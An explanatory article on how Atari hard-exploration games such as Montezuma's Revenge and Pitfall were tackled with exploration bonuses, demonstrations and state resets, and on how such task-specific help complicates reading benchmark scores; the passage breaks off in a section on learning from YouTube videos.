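# When a benchmark is "solved" with task-specific help: hard-exploration Atari games and the reading of AI evaluations today

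## The Atari benchmark and the two games that resisted it

Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall are games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. They became well-known tests in artificial intelligence research in the 2010s because learning programs that did well on dozens of other Atari games scored nothing, or almost nothing, on these two. Between 2016 and 2021, several research groups announced breakthroughs on one or both games. Many of the results relied on something besides the learning algorithm: a recording of a person playing the game, the ability to save and reload positions, an emulator that behaves identically on every run, or code written by hand to extract information about that particular game. Researchers disagreed about whether anyone had solved the games, and people who had made forecasts about Atari had to decide which results would count.

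The disagreement stems from a general problem with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems, and a score matters mostly as evidence of how the system would do on other tasks. Task-specific help, meaning anything people supply for one task or benchmark that a system would not have on a new task, weakens that evidence. For example, a program trained on the recorded solution to a maze may get through that maze every time and be useless in the next one. The same problem now affects how people interpret language models' results in olympiad mathematics, interactive puzzles and safety testing.

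### Learning from reward

Both games entered AI research as problems in reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal. The learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is called the environment. In an Atari game, the state of the environment includes where every object is, which items the player holds, and how many lives remain. At each step the agent chooses an action, such as moving the joystick left or pressing the button. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which on Atari is the number of points the player gains or loses at that step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives the probability of each action in every state. An episode is one play of the game, from the starting position to a natural end, often the loss of the last life.

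Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, model this as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function p(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function r(s, a, s′). Many algorithms find a policy by estimating the value of each action, q(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]. This is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a usual setting on Atari, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1%.

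A new agent begins with more or less random actions. If some bring a reward, the algorithm makes those actions more likely in future. Until the first reward arrives, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce, and agents have trouble getting past this stage in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall.

### A test of general competence

The two games became research problems through a platform released with *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013). The platform connects a learning program to an emulator, which is software that imitates the old console. The program receives the screen image and the score and sends back joystick movements. The platform was meant to test general competence, so one algorithm should do well on as many games as possible without information about any particular game.

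Atari games suited this purpose because they differ a good deal from one another, are hard enough to interest people, and were made long before by independent companies that weren't thinking about reinforcement learning. The last reason matters more than it may seem, because a researcher who designs both the algorithm and the test can fit one to the other without meaning to.

Bellemare and colleagues also guarded against tuning by adjusting their algorithms' settings on only five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and then running the algorithms once on fifty others. Grace (2020) quotes how they picked the fifty in *Atari early*, a post for the research group AI Impacts. Of the 381 Atari 2600 games that Wikipedia listed in July 2012, 123 had their own page and a single-player mode, ran in the emulator, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. The researchers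 drew the fifty at random from these 123. The fifty were intended as held-out tasks, meaning tasks that neither the system nor the people who built and tuned it had seen beforehand.

According to Machado and colleagues, later researchers applied the split inconsistently. Some chose their settings using the whole suite, and some chose separate settings for each game. Researchers also introduced smaller leaks, such as ending a training episode whenever the player lost a life, which uses information that the screen and score alone do not supply. Montezuma's Revenge was one of the fifty test games, but once research groups began to work on it specifically, it was no longer a game nobody had prepared for.

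Montezuma's Revenge was hard for programs from the start. In the 2013 results, the best learning algorithm averaged 10.7 points and random play averaged 0.3. The first item a player can collect is worth 100. The platform also let programs save and restore the emulator's state, so a planning program could try out moves before committing to them. A tree search that did this scored 0, even though it had a perfect copy of the game to experiment in.

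### DQN in 2015

Two years later DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published the deep Q-network, or DQN, in the journal *Nature*. DQN estimates the action values q(s, a) with a neural network that takes the screen's pixels as input. It stores past experience and trains on random samples from the store, a technique called experience replay. The main point of *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's own summary (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), is that DQN used the same network design and settings on all 49 games. It beat earlier learning methods on 43 of them, and on more than half it reached over 75% of the level of a professional human games tester.

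That percentage comes from a formula which most later work on Atari took over:

normalised score = 100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play therefore scores 0 and the human tester scores 100. The tester, whose score is the human baseline the system is compared with, had about two hours to practise each game.

DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, as *Nature DQN*, an online commentary on the paper, points out. Machado and colleagues later trained DQN again on 60 games, for up to 200 million frames per game, or about 38 days of continuous play. It occasionally found rewards in Montezuma's Revenge but did not learn to obtain them consistently, and it made hardly any progress on Pitfall. An agent can be "human-level on more than half the games" and still fail completely on a few, and for years these two were among the few. DeepMind (2020) wrote that deep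 reinforcement learning agents had consistently failed to score on four games: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing. That was too strong a claim for Montezuma's Revenge, where algorithms with an exploration bonus, an extra reward the algorithm gives itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, had already passed 11,000 points.

### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

The player of Montezuma's Revenge moves a small figure through a series of chambers, collecting keys and diamonds and avoiding enemies and traps. The first level has 24 rooms, but a player doesn't need to visit all of them. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) describes three distinct levels, followed by levels that are nearly identical except for the timing of events. A player who can get through these can keep scoring, so the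 total score depends partly on how long the session lasts.

The first reward is a key in the first room. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, break the route to it into five stages: climbing down a ladder, getting down a rope, climbing down a second ladder to the floor, jumping over a skull, and climbing up a third ladder to the key. The chance that random play reaches the key is the product of the chances at each stage. If each chance were one in ten, for example, the product would be one in 100,000. Salimans and Chen report that random play actually earns about one reward every half-million steps.

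None of the stages before the key earns a point. An agent that reaches the skull and an agent that walks straight off the first ledge both score zero, so the algorithm can't use the score to favor the first agent's actions. Training for longer is also inefficient, because without intermediate rewards the expected time to find one exact sequence of N actions grows exponentially with N. In a toy problem with two possible actions at each step, only one of them right, the agent needs on the order of 2^N steps, or about a million for N = 20.

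A rough calculation fits what happened to DQN. If each step lasts four frames, a common choice, then 200 million frames make 50 million steps, in which random play would reach the key about a hundred times. Those successes are enough for the reward to appear in the records but too few to learn from reliably. Rewards after the key can be hundreds of precise actions apart.

Researchers call these hard-exploration games. Random play almost never earns a reward in them, so a learner gets little or nothing to learn from. Trying everything is not feasible, because the console's 1,024 bits of working memory allow up to 2^1024 different states.

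### Why Pitfall is harder

In Pitfall the player runs through a jungle, swings on ropes over water, jumps over crocodiles and rolling barrels, and looks for treasure. Lehman and colleagues count 32 positive rewards scattered over 255 rooms. That already gives a random player less to find than in Montezuma's Revenge, and the game also deducts a few points for many actions, such as running into an enemy. A new agent meets these penalties long before it finds any treasure.

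Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, call rewards of this sort deceptive, meaning that they steer the learner in the wrong direction, whereas merely sparse rewards leave it without information. An agent that explores Pitfall at random mostly loses points and ends below zero, while an agent that does nothing ends at exactly zero. An algorithm that makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely will therefore make doing nothing more likely. Ecoffet and colleagues report that trained agents stood completely still or moved back and forth near the start, because the algorithm had found no policy that scored better. A published score of 0 on Pitfall can thus come from an agent that has learned to stay where it is.

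Pitfall is also difficult because some rooms in different places look exactly alike, so the agent cannot always tell from the current screen where it is.

### What counts as a human score

At least three human baselines are in use for Montezuma's Revenge, and the highest is more than 250 times the lowest. The table applies each one to the same score, 11,347 points, which Lehman and colleagues reported in late 2018 as the best average any earlier algorithm had reached. The random-play score is so close to zero that it can be left out of the formula.

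| Human baseline | Points | Normalised score of an agent with 11,347 points |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 239% |
| Average of human experts | 34,900 | 33% |
| World record | 1,219,200 | 0.9% |

The same agent can accurately be described as well above human level, a third of the way there, or nowhere near it, and the writer of a press release can choose any of the three. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2021), the source of the 4,753, defines "solved" as surpassing human performance and uses the average human for comparison. By that definition, earlier algorithms had already solved Montezuma's Revenge, although they rarely finished its first level and most people would not call that solving the game.

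"Expert" is also a loose term. The 34,900 figure comes from Lehman and colleagues, who describe it as the average for human experts. Salimans and Chen, who called themselves novices, scored 71,500 with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. They say expert players report scores more than ten times higher, above 700,000, without such a tool. The spread is smaller for Pitfall because its treasures run out. The average human score is 6,463 and the highest attainable is about 112,000.

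### An emulator that never varies

The human baseline gives a score its meaning, but how an agent can earn that score depends on the test rules, and on Atari the most important rule concerned randomness. Neither the original console nor the emulator in the Arcade Learning Environment has a source of randomness, so every game begins in the same state and the same sequence of actions always leads to the same result. A program can therefore score well by memorising a good sequence and replaying it without using the screen. Engineers call this open-loop control, as opposed to a closed-loop policy, which uses the current state to choose each action.

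Some of the researchers behind the platform wrote a program called the Brute to find out how far memorising alone could go. It keeps a tree of every sequence of actions and observations it has encountered, along with the rewards. Because nothing varies between runs, one visit to a branch shows exactly what it yields. The Brute replays the best sequence found so far, occasionally tries a random action, and keeps any change that scores more points. In an early comparison it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games, a result that reflects the design of the test as much as the quality of the learning methods.

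Researchers had been trying to prevent this for some years, usually with random no-op starts. The emulator runs a random number of "no-ops", actions that do nothing, for 0 to 30 steps before the agent takes over. This shifts the timing of the opening, but afterwards the game is as predictable as before. There are at most 31 openings, so a program could in principle memorise a sequence of actions for each. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well under this rule, and that the waiting has no effect in Freeway.

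They proposed sticky actions instead. At every time step the emulator ignores the agent's new action with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous one. A single slip of this kind is small, and an agent that watches the screen can correct for it. A memorised sequence cannot adapt. If it contains twenty changes of action, all twenty go through on time with probability 0.75^20, or about once in 300 attempts. Machado and colleagues ran the Brute and DQN with and without the rule, for 50 million frames per game, and averaged the last 100 episodes of training:

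| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN when the games were deterministic. With sticky actions, the Brute lost around nine-tenths of its score or more in both games, while DQN's score stayed roughly the same. So sticky actions work as their designers intended, penalising memorising while mostly leaving other learning unaffected. However, the test covered a small sample of five games, which did not include Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall.

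The evidence from Montezuma's Revenge itself comes from a single trained agent. Salimans and Chen's agent scored 74,500 points under the ordinary rules. Random no-op starts did not significantly lower its score, but sticky actions reduced its average to about 10,000. Salimans and Chen report an anecdotal impression that such disturbances also lower human players' scores, though by less. Some of the drop may therefore come from the game becoming harder, and the rest is brittleness that no-op starts had failed to reveal. Both rules remained in use for some time, so a Montezuma's Revenge score from those years is hard to interpret without knowing which one applied.

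### Four kinds of help

Demonstrations, state resets, a deterministic emulator and hand-crafted features recur throughout the work on the two games. Researchers can use all of them in training and remove them for the final test, where the agent plays from the screen like any other. The score then looks the same as one reached without help, so a reader has to check the description of the training to tell the difference.

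A demonstration is a recording of a person or program completing the task. It removes most of the exploration problem because it shows the agent the route to the key, which the agent would otherwise have to find by chance. It also requires that somebody can already do the task. Machado and colleagues observed in 2017 that the only successes on Pitfall had come from methods that learned from demonstrations in some form.

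A state reset loads a saved emulator state so that play resumes from a chosen point. Salimans and Chen combined resets with a demonstration by taking saved states from their recorded run and letting the agent begin a single jump away from the key. Any simulator can in principle offer resets, so this help carries over to a new simulated task, but not to a robot in a real building, where there is no saved state to load.

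A deterministic emulator also lets a program return reliably to a distant room, by repeating the moves that led there. A single trial is enough to show what a sequence of moves will do. But tree search scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, which indicates that neither resets nor determinism is sufficient alone, because a program has to find a good sequence before it can repeat it.

Hand-crafted features are facts about a game, such as the room number or the keys held, that code written for that game extracts. Papers often call them "domain knowledge". For Go-Explore, Ecoffet and colleagues wrote simple detectors that found the character's position on the screen, and combined them with their own knowledge of the map. Pitfall has rooms that look identical, so the room number gives the program information that a single screen cannot. Of the four kinds of help, this is the most specific to one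 game. The code that recognises a room in Pitfall is of no use in Montezuma's Revenge, and a third game would need new code again.

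## Exploration bonuses: a general method tuned on one game

Some of the early progress on Montezuma's Revenge came without demonstrations, state resets or hand-crafted features. Researchers changed the reward instead. At each step the agent receives

r = r_ext + β · r_int

where r_ext is the game's own points, r_int is the exploration bonus, and β sets how much the bonus counts. Climbing down the first ladder still earns no points, but it earns a bonus for reaching somewhere new, so the algorithm has something to reinforce long before the agent gets to the key. Nothing in the formula refers to a particular game, and the same code can run on all of them.

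### Counting visits

The simplest bonus is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state. A state visited four times earns half the bonus of a state visited once, and a state visited a hundred times earns a tenth. The formula uses a square root because the uncertainty in an estimate also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as observations accumulate, so the bonus is largest where the agent knows least about the rewards and the effects of its actions. For problems with few enough states to list, theorists have proved limits on how far an agent with such a bonus can fall short of the best policy.

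Plain counting fails on Atari because almost every screen differs from every earlier one in some detail, such as the position of the skull. Nearly all counts stay at zero or one, so everything looks equally new.

### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, estimated the counts from a density model, which is a program that assigns each screen a probability based on the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen, and ρ′ the probability the model would give it after one more sighting. If the model kept true counts, ρ would equal N/n and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of screens. Bellemare and colleagues required the same relation of any density model and solved the two equations for N:

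N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

The result, N̂, is the pseudo-count. It is large when one more sighting barely changes the screen's probability, which means the screen is familiar, and small when the probability jumps.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, use a model simple enough to check by hand. It has four possible observations and adds one to each count before computing proportions. Suppose an agent has seen the four kinds 63, 30, 3 and 0 times, a total of 96 observations. The model gives the third kind probability ρ = (3 + 1)/(96 + 4) = 0.04, and one more sighting would raise that to 5/101, or about 0.0495. The formula then gives N̂ = 4 and a bonus of 1/√4.

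| Times seen | ρ | ρ′ | Pseudo-count | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.64 | 0.6436 | 64 | 0.125 |
| 30 | 0.31 | 0.3168 | 31 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.0495 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0198 | 1 | 1 |

Here the pseudo-count is just the real count plus one, so it is no better than counting. It becomes useful when the model generalises. For Atari, Bellemare and colleagues shrank each screen to 42 by 42 grey pixels and predicted each pixel from its neighbours. A new screen can then have a high pseudo-count if it resembles common ones. They tested this on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side began near zero and grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings, though it was only a fraction of that number.

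The researchers then added the bonus to a version of DQN. After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the bonus had seen 15 of the first level's 24 rooms and the agent without it had seen two. (The researchers tracked this by reading the room number from the console's memory, which the agent could not access.) The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million, and one run consistently reached 6,600.

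Besides adding the bonus, Bellemare and colleagues mixed DQN's usual step-by-step estimates with the total reward the agent went on to collect. Without the mixing, the agent still explored more than one with no bonus, but its performance quickly deteriorated. When they added the bonus to a different learning algorithm, A3C, the average score on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames was 1,127 in the best of four test settings.

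The results on other games were mixed from the start. Out of 60 games, A3C failed to do at least 50% better than random play on 15 without the bonus and on 10 with it. But when DQN and the two versions of A3C were compared, A3C without the bonus came first on 26 games and A3C with the bonus on 24. On Pitfall, A3C's average score fell from −9 to −156 with the bonus, probably because more exploring means more penalties.

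### Random Network Distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the density model with a pair of neural networks. Their method, developed mainly at the AI company OpenAI and usually known as RND, works as follows:

1. The programmer gives one network, the target, random weights and never trains it. It turns each screen into a list of numbers. The numbers mean nothing, but the same screen always produces the same list.
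2. A second network, the predictor, receives the same screen and produces its own list.
3. The bonus is the squared difference between the two lists. If the target's output is (0.3, −1.2) and the predictor's is (0.1, −0.9), the bonus is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13, before some rescaling.
4. The algorithm trains the predictor on the screens the agent has visited, which lowers the bonus for those screens and for similar ones.

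This works because neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits by training a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of images of another digit. The predictor's error on new images of that other digit was smaller when the training set contained more examples of it.

RND has the agent predict a list of meaningless numbers rather than what happens next in the game, because an agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict the future can keep earning it from anything random, such as static on a television. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues ran into a version of it in Montezuma's Revenge, where sticky actions make the agent's own movements slightly random. An agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen kept moving back and forth between two rooms,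 since it could never be sure whether the next step would take it across the boundary, and it averaged 400 points. RND avoids this problem because the target's output depends only on the current screen.

The agents had no demonstrations and no access to the emulator's state, and they played with sticky actions. Most experiments ran for 1.97 billion frames, or a little over a year of continuous play. On Montezuma's Revenge, the RND agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), without the bonus and 4,753 for the average human. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the first level. Agents that received only the bonus, without the game's points, still found more than half of the rooms.

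The benefit was uneven on five other hard-exploration games. The bonus raised the average score from 0 to 1,859 on Venture and from 105 to 8,666 on Private Eye. It made little difference on Gravitar and Solaris, and the agent found no treasure on Pitfall with or without the bonus.

RND agents rarely got past the first level, which has four keys and six doors. Each key opens any door but works only once, and the last room lies behind two doors. The player therefore has to save two keys and walk past nearer doors that would bring points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points, so the agent saved them only occasionally, by chance.

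### Why sources quote different averages for RND

Chovanec, in *challenging Montezuma's Revenge*, a set of lecture slides, repeats a public leaderboard's figure of 8,152 for RND. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, the company's announcement of the method, gives an average of 10,000. Both are correct, because Burda and colleagues ran the method at several scales:

| Games played in parallel | Frames | Average score | Best result |
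|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.6 billion | 7,570 | 17,500 in a single game |
| 128 (main comparison) | 1.97 billion | 8,152 | not given |
| 1,024 | 16 billion | 10,070 | 14,415, the average of the best run |

The score of 17,500 comes from one run out of ten, which was the only one to reach all 24 rooms and passed the first level once. Each run in the largest experiment used more than eight years' worth of play. The Go-Explore researchers give 11,347 as the best earlier average, presumably referring to RND. That figure matches none of these scores, but lies between the average of the largest experiment and the average of its best run.

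The results also depend a good deal on chance. When Burda and colleagues repeated one experiment with ten new random seeds, the results differed sharply from those of the first five. They suspected that much depends on a few early either-or choices, such as whether the agent leaves the first room to the left or right. Small differences between average scores on this game are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

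### The same bonuses on sixty games

By 2019 the published results differed in learning algorithm, training time and test rules, so nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from the bonuses. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) changed only the exploration method. Every agent used the same learner, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, and trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions.

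They compared four bonuses. One was RND. Two were pseudo-counts, one using the 2016 density model (known as CTS) and the other using a neural network, as in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017). The fourth, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), rewards errors in predicting the consequences of the agent's actions. They also ran two methods without a bonus. NoisyNets adds random noise to the network's weights. ε-greedy, the simplest method in common use, takes a random action with a small probability, which fell to 1% here, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

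As was usual in the field, they chose the settings for each bonus by its score on Montezuma's Revenge. These are the final scores on the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues had classed in 2016 as hard to explore with sparse rewards:

| Game | ε-greedy | RND | Pseudo-counts (CTS) | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 |
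| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 4,340 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,646 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 3,025 |
| Pitfall | −5 | −2 | −7 | −16 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.9 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and pseudo-counts scored more than six times as high as ε-greedy. But with the same learner, RND (2018) was hardly better than pseudo-counts (2016). On the other six games, their advantage over ε-greedy disappeared. ε-greedy outscored both on four of them, although the gaps on Venture and Solaris were too small to mean much.

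Results on the full suite are similar. By average score, RND did better than ε-greedy on 25 of the 60 games, worse on 34 and the same on one. Most of the differences are small, but on Chopper Command RND scored 2,675 and ε-greedy 12,578. Ali Taïga and colleagues found that results on Montezuma's Revenge were anticorrelated with results on the suite as a whole. NoisyNets, which had done worse than most of the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, gave the most consistent improvements. When training was extended to a billion frames, most scores on the hard games levelled off or fell, and only RND on Montezuma's Revenge gained from the extra time.

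The study's treatment of RND has a weakness. An earlier workshop version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), acknowledges that the researchers used only the bonus and left out other techniques that had been critical to RND's original result. For instance, they used a discount factor of 0.99, while Burda and colleagues had found that 0.999 for the game's points greatly improved the score. The 5,199 therefore measures one component of RND, with a different learner and about a tenth of the training, and is not a failed attempt to reproduce 8,152.

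Burda and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their results suggest they could argue that the bonus did help the learner they were using. On Venture, PPO scored 0 without the bonus and 1,859 with it, whereas Rainbow reached 1,592 with only ε-greedy. A bonus can apparently make up for a weakness in the learner and then become redundant once the learner improves. Ali Taïga and colleagues similarly suggest, though they did not test it, that Rainbow may not need a bonus to return to rare but informative experiences because it already replays them more often than others.

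*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020), by another group, reports a compatible result from a simpler change, which lets a random action in ε-greedy repeat for many steps. Across 57 Atari games, this improved scores on the hard-exploration games with little or no loss on the rest.

### How tuning becomes task-specific help

The Arcade Learning Environment separates games for tuning from games for testing. Exploration researchers instead tuned on Montezuma's Revenge, one of the test games, and then reported results for that game and a handful of similar ones.

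Tuning an algorithm on a game puts information about that game into the agent, even if the code contains nothing about keys or ladders. For ICM alone, Ali Taïga and colleagues tried six values of one setting and nine of another, up to 54 combinations, and judged them by the final score on Montezuma's Revenge. Keeping the best combination means using the game to design the agent. The effect can be large. OpenAI reported that seemingly small implementation details determined whether an agent never left the first room or could pass the level. Burda and colleagues compared discount factors on Montezuma's Revenge and then used the better one for all six of their games.

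But settings are only part of the explanation. Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned RND and CTS on Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q*bert and Breakout, and even ended up with the same bonus weight for RND as before. Both methods still did far better than ε-greedy on Montezuma's Revenge and added little on most other games. So the success on Montezuma's Revenge did not depend on tuning on that game, and badly chosen settings do not explain the poor results elsewhere.

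The choice of method is the more likely explanation. For several years, researchers judged progress in exploration by scores on Montezuma's Revenge, so they had good reason to develop ideas that raised those scores and drop the rest. The game also suits novelty bonuses unusually well, because its rooms look different from one another and a player who keeps reaching new rooms will usually find more points. Seeing something new helps much less in a game like Chopper Command, where the points come from shooting things.

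Tuning an exploration bonus on one game is a weaker form of task-specific help than providing a recorded solution. A recorded solution is useless in another game, but a bonus will still run there and sometimes helps. RND's 8,152 points are good evidence that it explores Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations. The results on the full suite are a much better guide than this score to how it would do on other games.

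### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Chen notes in an MIT thesis, *Understanding Bonus-Based Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, that exploration bonuses succeeded on Montezuma's Revenge but have not been widely adopted. Researchers have kept working on their known defects. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) identifies two in RND: the random network needs careful initialisation, and the bonus fades as the predictor learns. DeepMind also tried to address the fading bonus with its Never Give Up agent. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's outputs from a probability distribution to make the bonus more consistent, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tries to make exploration robust to noise by monitoring how much the agent is learning.

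Recent comparisons suggest that no single bonus is best in every setting. In *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), each type of bonus had advantages in particular settings. Agents seeking novelty sometimes got stuck going back and forth between a few states, and combinations of bonuses tended to do better. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, tested how well an agent's exploration prepared it for later tasks in movement, object handling and open-ended games. Curiosity bonuses did best overall when the agent also learned to reconstruct what it saw, but the best combination varied between experiments. For transfer to new tasks built from familiar visual parts, the best bonus combined novelty within the current episode with novelty over the agent's lifetime.

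Viteri and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such failures. They imagine a machine with a display and an alarm that will ring once, at an unknown time, or never. The agent can start by inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display blank from then on. Or it can play with the display, which keeps showing random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. Inspecting teaches the agent more about the machine, but the pseudo-count bonus from the worked example is higher for playing, because a changing display keeps producing observations with lower counts than a blank one. Viteri and colleagues prove that when the agent adds up its bonuses over 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the total skips the inspection. Some prediction-based bonuses fail in the same way. The proof applies to policies that maximise the bonus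 exactly, and a real agent may learn useful things on the way to such a policy.

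## Human demonstrations: learning from a recorded solution

An agent trained with an exploration bonus still has to find its own way to the key. In 2018 three groups of researchers instead used recordings of people who already knew the way. Salimans and Chen at OpenAI used a single recorded game of Montezuma's Revenge, one DeepMind team used YouTube videos, and another used a few games by an expert player. Their agents scored between 29,384 and 74,500 on Montezuma's Revenge. In the largest RND experiment, which OpenAI published later that year, the agent averaged about 10,000.

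### The backward algorithm

Salimans and Chen's method needs a recording with saved emulator states along the way. They made theirs with the rewinding tool, and it ends at 71,500 points after about 15 minutes of play. Training then works backwards through the recording:

1. The program sets a starting mark near the end of the recording. It loads saved states from a short stretch just before the mark into 1,024 copies of the game, and the agent plays on from there.
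2. For each attempt, the program compares the agent's points with the points the demonstrator collected over the same part of the game. Matching or beating the demonstrator counts as a success.
3. PPO, the learning algorithm that RND also used, updates the policy from all the attempts.
4. If at least 20% of the attempts succeeded, the program moves the mark back a little. Otherwise the agent keeps practising from the same place.
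5. The cycle repeats until the mark reaches the beginning. The agent then plays the whole game without the recording.

To learn to reach the first key, the agent first practises the final jump, then the climb up the last ladder, then the jump over the skull, and so on back to the start of the room.

The agent learns from the game's points and never trains on the demonstrator's moves. Its network has a memory of recent screens, so before each attempt the program replays the last few recorded actions to fill that memory, leaving them out of the training data. Ecoffet and colleagues later reused the algorithm in Go-Explore, with recordings made by their program instead of by humans.

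The starting point had to move back gradually. An earlier group had started Atari games from recorded states without working back towards the beginning, and Salimans and Chen found that the demonstration was of little use that way. They also tried moving the starting point on a fixed schedule, but this did not work well on Montezuma's Revenge, and the program had to adjust the pace to the agent's success.

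### Why starting near the end saves so much time

Suppose the route to a reward has n steps, random play gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ends the attempt. An agent that starts at the beginning has to get all n steps right, which takes about (1/p)ⁿ attempts.

An agent that starts one step from the end needs only about 1/p attempts. Once it has learned that step, the program moves the starting point back one step. The agent again needs about 1/p attempts, because it already knows the rest of the route. A route of n steps therefore takes about n/p attempts in total.

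| Steps (n) | Chance of each (p) | Attempts from the beginning | Attempts from saved points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/10 | 100,000 | 50 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 10 billion | 100 |
| 20 | 1/2 | about 1 million | 40 |

The first row uses the five stages on the way to the key and the same made-up one-in-ten chance as before. Doubling the length of the route multiplies the work by 100,000 for an agent that starts at the beginning, but only by two for an agent with saved points.

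Salimans and Chen described the learning time as linear in n in their July 2018 announcement, but as quadratic in the paper they published that December. The two descriptions may be counting different things. The number of attempts is linear, as in the table. But each successful attempt has to run to the reward, which takes one step from the last saved point, two from the one before, and n from the beginning. These add up to n(n + 1)/2 steps, or 210 for n = 20. In a toy version of the problem, Salimans and Chen measured quadratic growth with the demonstration and exponential growth without it.

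The idealised calculation assumes that one success is enough to learn a step, that the agent never forgets it, and that someone has supplied saved points along a route that works. Training on Montezuma's Revenge took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and used about 50 billion frames, equivalent to 26 years of continuous play.

### What the agent with 74,500 points had learned

The finished agent scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes of play, 3,000 more than the recording. It mostly followed the demonstrator's route but picked up more diamonds. It also used a trick that was new to Salimans and Chen. Nearly nine minutes into the game, a key reappears, and the agent takes it and continues differently from the recording. Their paper calls this a feature of the game, but the notes to the published code, OpenAI's *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), describe it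 as a flaw in the emulator. If the notes are right, part of the agent's route depends on an emulator error and might not work on the original console.

The agent had learned more than a fixed sequence of moves. It chose its actions partly at random and acted at different intervals from those in the recording, so to get through the game it had to cope with states that were similar to the demonstrator's but hardly ever identical. It could not cope with much more variation than that, as its average score fell to about 10,000 under sticky actions and to 8,400 when the testers replaced one action in a hundred with a random one.

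The result is also hard to repeat. Some training runs never learned the game, and according to OpenAI, the successful run had to be restarted from a saved copy halfway through. Because each run required so much computation, Salimans and Chen could not measure how often the method works. The 74,500 is the score of one successful agent, whereas the RND figures average several runs.

The method did poorly on Gravitar and Pitfall. Salimans and Chen recorded demonstrations for both games but found no settings that let the agent work back through a whole recording. They suspected that these games are harder to see, since they themselves found them difficult to play on the small grey picture the agent receives, and larger networks helped somewhat. A recorded solution and state resets were therefore not enough for Pitfall, because the agent also has to learn to carry out the route.

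### Following a YouTube video

Few Atari players save emulator states for researchers, but many post videos. In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) trained agents from such videos, which contain pictures and sound but not the joystick movements. The pictures also differ from the emulator's in size, colour and resolution, and some have text or other images on top. A program that compares pixels will therefore often fail to recognise the same moment in two recordings.

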